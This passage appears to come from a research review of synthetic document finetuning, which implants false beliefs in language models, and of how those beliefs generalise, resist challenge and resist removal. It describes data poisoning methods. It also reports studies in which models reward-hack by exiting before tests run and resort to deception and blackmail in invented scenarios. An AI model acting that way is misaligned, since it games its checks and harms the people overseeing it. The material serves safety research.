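As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have edited facts that a model saw equally often but in different numbers of wordings. In the key–value account, the outcome would depend on whether the wordings share one key at the subject's name or have separate ones. *Behemoth* would be convenient for testing this because its data generator can already write facts in several sentence forms. Researchers could train one model on a single form and another on several, edit each fact through one prompt, and count how many of the other forms still produce the old answer.

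## Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

ROME and AlphaEdit write a new fact into the weights one sentence at a time, whereas synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses thousands of varied documents. If variety makes beliefs hard to remove, beliefs implanted with SDF should be among the hardest to remove. The main study of such beliefs is *Believe It or Not*, in which Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is 350°F.

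### Writing the documents

The procedure starts from a "universe context", a description of several paragraphs that presents a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. This partly addresses the complaint by Hase and colleagues that an edit alone doesn't specify its consequences. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the context could specify whether a year would still be the same length.

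A language model then writes the documents in stages:

1. It lists types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
2. It thinks of specific documents of each type.
3. It writes each one, at an average length of about 500 tokens.
4. It criticizes and revises the result.

Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, at a cost of about $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short tag, which they excluded from the loss. They finetuned the model on this mixture using LoRA, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

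It mattered a lot whether the documents agreed with the universe context and stated its claims directly. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no difference.

The facts fall into four classes:

| Class | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
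| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

### Using a belief and defending it

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth by testing how far a belief generalizes, whether it withstands challenge, and whether the model represents it like genuine knowledge. To test generalization, they gave the model problems that depend on the belief but don't ask about it. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe the heat safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted 450°F or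 350°F better, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Models trained with SDF applied most of the beliefs widely and kept them when challenged. The main exception was egregiously false facts. In the debates, the models often tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the universe context. More time to reason didn't dislodge the beliefs either. Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about the cake question and noted that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on 450°F. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document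 was in English. Removing such a belief completely would therefore mean removing it in those languages too.

The first alternative to SDF was prompting. A language model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact, and the best one was kept. The prompted model applied the fact about as widely as the SDF model but often dropped it when challenged.

AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief. The method edits single sentences, so Slocum and colleagues split the universe context into separate claims, such as one that changes the optimal temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. They also edited in many rewordings of each claim, but adding more did not consistently improve the results.

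So using many wordings isn't enough to produce a deep belief. However, this comparison changes both the training method and the type of text. Each AlphaEdit rewording was still a short sentence linking a subject to an object, while the synthetic documents showed the belief in use. The researchers also had trouble writing suitable sentences, because short ones left out the context that would have connected the claims, and longer ones put irrelevant information into the keys that AlphaEdit edits.

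### Varying the documents but not their number

In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues tested variety within SDF by keeping the corpus at 40,000 documents and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. The number ranged from a single instruction, which made every document a paraphrase of the universe context, to many instructions, which produced documents of many kinds.

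Making the training documents more diverse hardly changed the answers to direct questions. A model trained only on paraphrases would answer that cakes bake at 450°F about as reliably as one trained on diverse documents. But models trained on diverse documents did much better on the indirect tests, where they had to use the belief in a task or work out what followed from it.

Every model in this experiment trained on the same number of documents, so the number of documents can't explain the difference. This controls for quantity better than the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a fact taught in three wordings also got three times the training. The control is still imperfect, because documents of different kinds may differ in length and in how often they state the fact outright.

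A second experiment kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so the model saw each one more often. This made little difference for the more plausible facts. For one egregious fact, belief under direct questioning was 80% when the model trained on 40,000 documents, but 50% when it made about 20 passes through 2,000 documents. Repetition could therefore replace variety when the claim was easy to believe, at least for direct answers.

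Neither experiment included a model that learned a fact from one repeated sentence. Even the least diverse corpus in the first experiment consisted of 40,000 paraphrases, far more rewording than in any of the unlearning studies. The comparison is therefore between many rewordings of one text and many kinds of text. The result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that, in pretraining, blog posts and textbook chapters about a document helped models more than paraphrases of it did.

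Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the belief into its other knowledge. A less interesting explanation is that diverse documents state more of the belief's consequences. Someone writing a training manual for bakery staff in a world where cakes are baked at 450°F would probably include the safety rules that a test question later asks about. The model could then repeat those rules without inferring anything, like the small models in Iofinova and Alistarh's work that memorized where Mary lived separately from where she worked. One could distinguish between the two explanations by leaving the tested consequences out of all the documents.

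The two explanations make different predictions about removal. If the model derives the safety rules from a single belief about temperature, removing that belief should change its answers about safety too. If it learned the rules separately, they could survive the removal and might even let someone infer the temperature again. The diversity test can't settle this, because the researchers measured the depth of the beliefs after implanting them and never tried to remove them.

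### Where the beliefs are weak

Implausible beliefs are brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a false fact before training predicted fairly well how deeply SDF could implant it, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests.

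The researchers also looked for the beliefs in the model's activations. They trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, then applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a implant as successful if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original one as false. Both SDF and prompting usually met this standard, except on the most egregious facts. By this measure, SDF usually led the model to represent the original claim as false, in addition to teaching it the new one.

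A stricter test, however, detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that they had not implanted. They trained adversarial probes to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 and tested them on the remaining one. The probes missed only the most plausible falsehoods, including all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it.

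A model may represent an implanted fact differently from genuine knowledge and still believe it. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect traces of that. Still, an unlearning algorithm might be able to target implanted beliefs by using a direction that separates them from genuine knowledge. The most plausible implanted beliefs would then be the hardest to target.

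SDF can also change beliefs that the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained finished chat models on documents about invented AI behaviours. After this training, the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%, and the probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a smaller study, reports that SDF altered unrelated beliefs in a 3-billion-parameter model, but much less in an 8-billion-parameter one.

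Some of the apparent depth of implanted beliefs could therefore come from the model becoming worse at telling fact from fiction. Nutter and colleagues found that a tag like the one used in *Believe It or Not* reduced this problem. In one set of models, it lowered the average probability given to invented names from 59% to 28%. The tag didn't eliminate the problem, and it also weakened the behaviour they were trying to implant.

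### An old association that survived

*Believe It or Not* tests what a model says and does right after SDF. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether an implanted belief would also change what the model learned later.

In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its training to get a reward it doesn't deserve. For example, it can write a program that exits before its tests run and so appears to pass them. Models that learn to do this sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated situations, perhaps because pretraining has associated cheating with bad character. Telling the model in the training prompt that the exploit is acceptable can prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from SDF.

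Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed the usual tests of belief. It described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. The researchers then gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing the tests until it cheated nearly every time.

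The belief did not protect against misbehaviour such as deception and blackmail. On a combined misbehaviour score, models trained with SDF scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without SDF. Part of the gap existed before the reward training, because SDF had already made the model behave worse in one scenario, but excluding that scenario did not change the conclusion.

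SDF could influence later learning when it had no earlier association to overcome. In another experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, models trained on these documents justified their ethical choices by consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at the scale they used, can add an association but has difficulty overriding an existing one. The model acquired a favourable view of reward hacking but kept whatever linked reward hacking to misconduct. In AGM's terms, its beliefs expanded without the contraction that revision requires.

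This is some evidence that associations from pretraining resist removal, even by a large and varied set of documents. It doesn't show that variety is the reason, since pretraining used thousands of times more text than SDF did here. The documents might also have strengthened the old association by discussing reward hacking so much, which is the explanation Jose and Stastny favour for the higher scores. They used one model and one set of problems, and the belief they implanted was closer to a value judgement than to a factual claim about cake.

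### Deep beliefs that live in the prompt

A belief can do well on tests of depth and still be trivial to remove. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts, with 200 to 500 documents for most of them. They trained Qwen3-8B on these documents with the matching fact in the field, then filled the field with facts the model had never trained on.

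An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the model also performed nearly as well as one trained with ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on rough estimates.

The model's activations showed little sign of doubt. Sutradhar and Roger examined them with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely in the output. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared about as rarely as when an SDF model discussed its implanted belief.

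The new facts were never in this model's weights, so deleting a line from the prompt removes them completely. Training also included ordinary requests with the prompt field empty or missing, to keep the model's behaviour unchanged when the prompt gave it no fact to believe. A model can therefore score highly for generality even if its new beliefs don't resist removal at all.

The two methods did differ in how well they resisted argument. When a user questioned an answer twice, citing authoritative sources the second time, a model given a fact in its prompt was more likely to abandon it than an SDF model was to abandon an implanted fact. Further training that rewarded the prompted model for not mentioning its prompt narrowed the gap. But that training used nearly the same measure as the tests, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes high scores harder to trust.

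### Undoing an implanted belief

A belief that resists argument may not resist unlearning, because a debate only adds text to the prompt, while gradient ascent changes the weights directly, without relying on argument. Studies of editing have already shown that resistance to these two kinds of change can differ. How often a fact appeared in training affected edits made through the prompt more clearly than edits made to the weights.

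Anyone who kept the original weights can remove an SDF belief exactly by going back to them, as with any finetuned fact. The change to the weights can also be very small and simple. Slocum and colleagues implanted strong beliefs with rank-one updates, the most restricted kind LoRA allows, although this took ten passes through the documents instead of one. Removing a belief is harder for someone who has only the finished model and doesn't know how the weights were changed, which is also the more realistic case.

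Researchers could test whether variety matters in that case by trying to unlearn the belief from models at both ends of the diversity test. No such comparison seems to have been published, but a student project by Le-Cascarino, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, implants a belief with SDF and then tries to reverse it, tracking the model's answers to 34 questions throughout. It is too small to settle how implanted beliefs behave in general.

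Larger studies have tested whether implanted beliefs survive later training with other aims. Nutter and colleagues trained an unfinished version of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, then on 200,000 examples of instruction following, science and programming. The model still rated the invented organizations and people in the documents 94–95% likely to be real, compared with 53% for a comparison model not trained on them. It scored 46 out of 100 on a test of how strongly it expressed the animal-welfare value, against 29 for the comparison model and 66 for a model trained on the documents last.

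An implanted disposition lasted less well. Nutter and colleagues also tested 120-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on documents about how an AI should behave. The table shows how often the models resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario:

| Stage of training | With the documents | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 0% | 19% |
| After instruction training | 31.5% | 37% |
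| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% |

Most of the benefit disappeared during instruction training. The two experiments used different models, documents and tests, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that facts last longer than dispositions. The later training did not contradict the documents in either experiment, so the results are about fading and provide little evidence about deliberate removal.

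Training on contrary text is a more direct way to reverse a belief. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that false synthetic documents made models only slightly slower to learn true information on the same subject, though the researchers suspect that the documents never implanted a coherent belief. Counter-documents would probably work better if they stated the truth instead of repeating the falsehood with a denial attached. When Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of each synthetic document that its contents were false, the model still came to believe all but the egregious claims.

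Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, did try to correct implanted falsehoods, but they had implanted them with template sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" rather than with SDF. They trained eight models on 1,000 sentences for each false capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases.

Each model then played a guessing game. A board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital was among four of them. A fixed rule used the answers to choose a city. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true sentences. The models had learned to state the falsehood but seldom relied on it, much as the diversity test would suggest.

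Further training on the true capitals restored the correct answers but not the decisions in the game. Tian and Rizoiu interpret this as a gap between a model's answers and what its decisions are based on. Some of the failure to recover could be general damage from so much repetitive training, since in other runs even models trained only on true sentences became bad at producing decisions.

A second experiment used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for starting bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers about the fires from models trained on the posts, 15 stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected versions and 1 of 36 from models trained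 on neutral text. Some of these answers did not include the false number. A model could therefore pass an unlearning test that covered only the number of arrests, while its other answers still included the claim about arson arrests.
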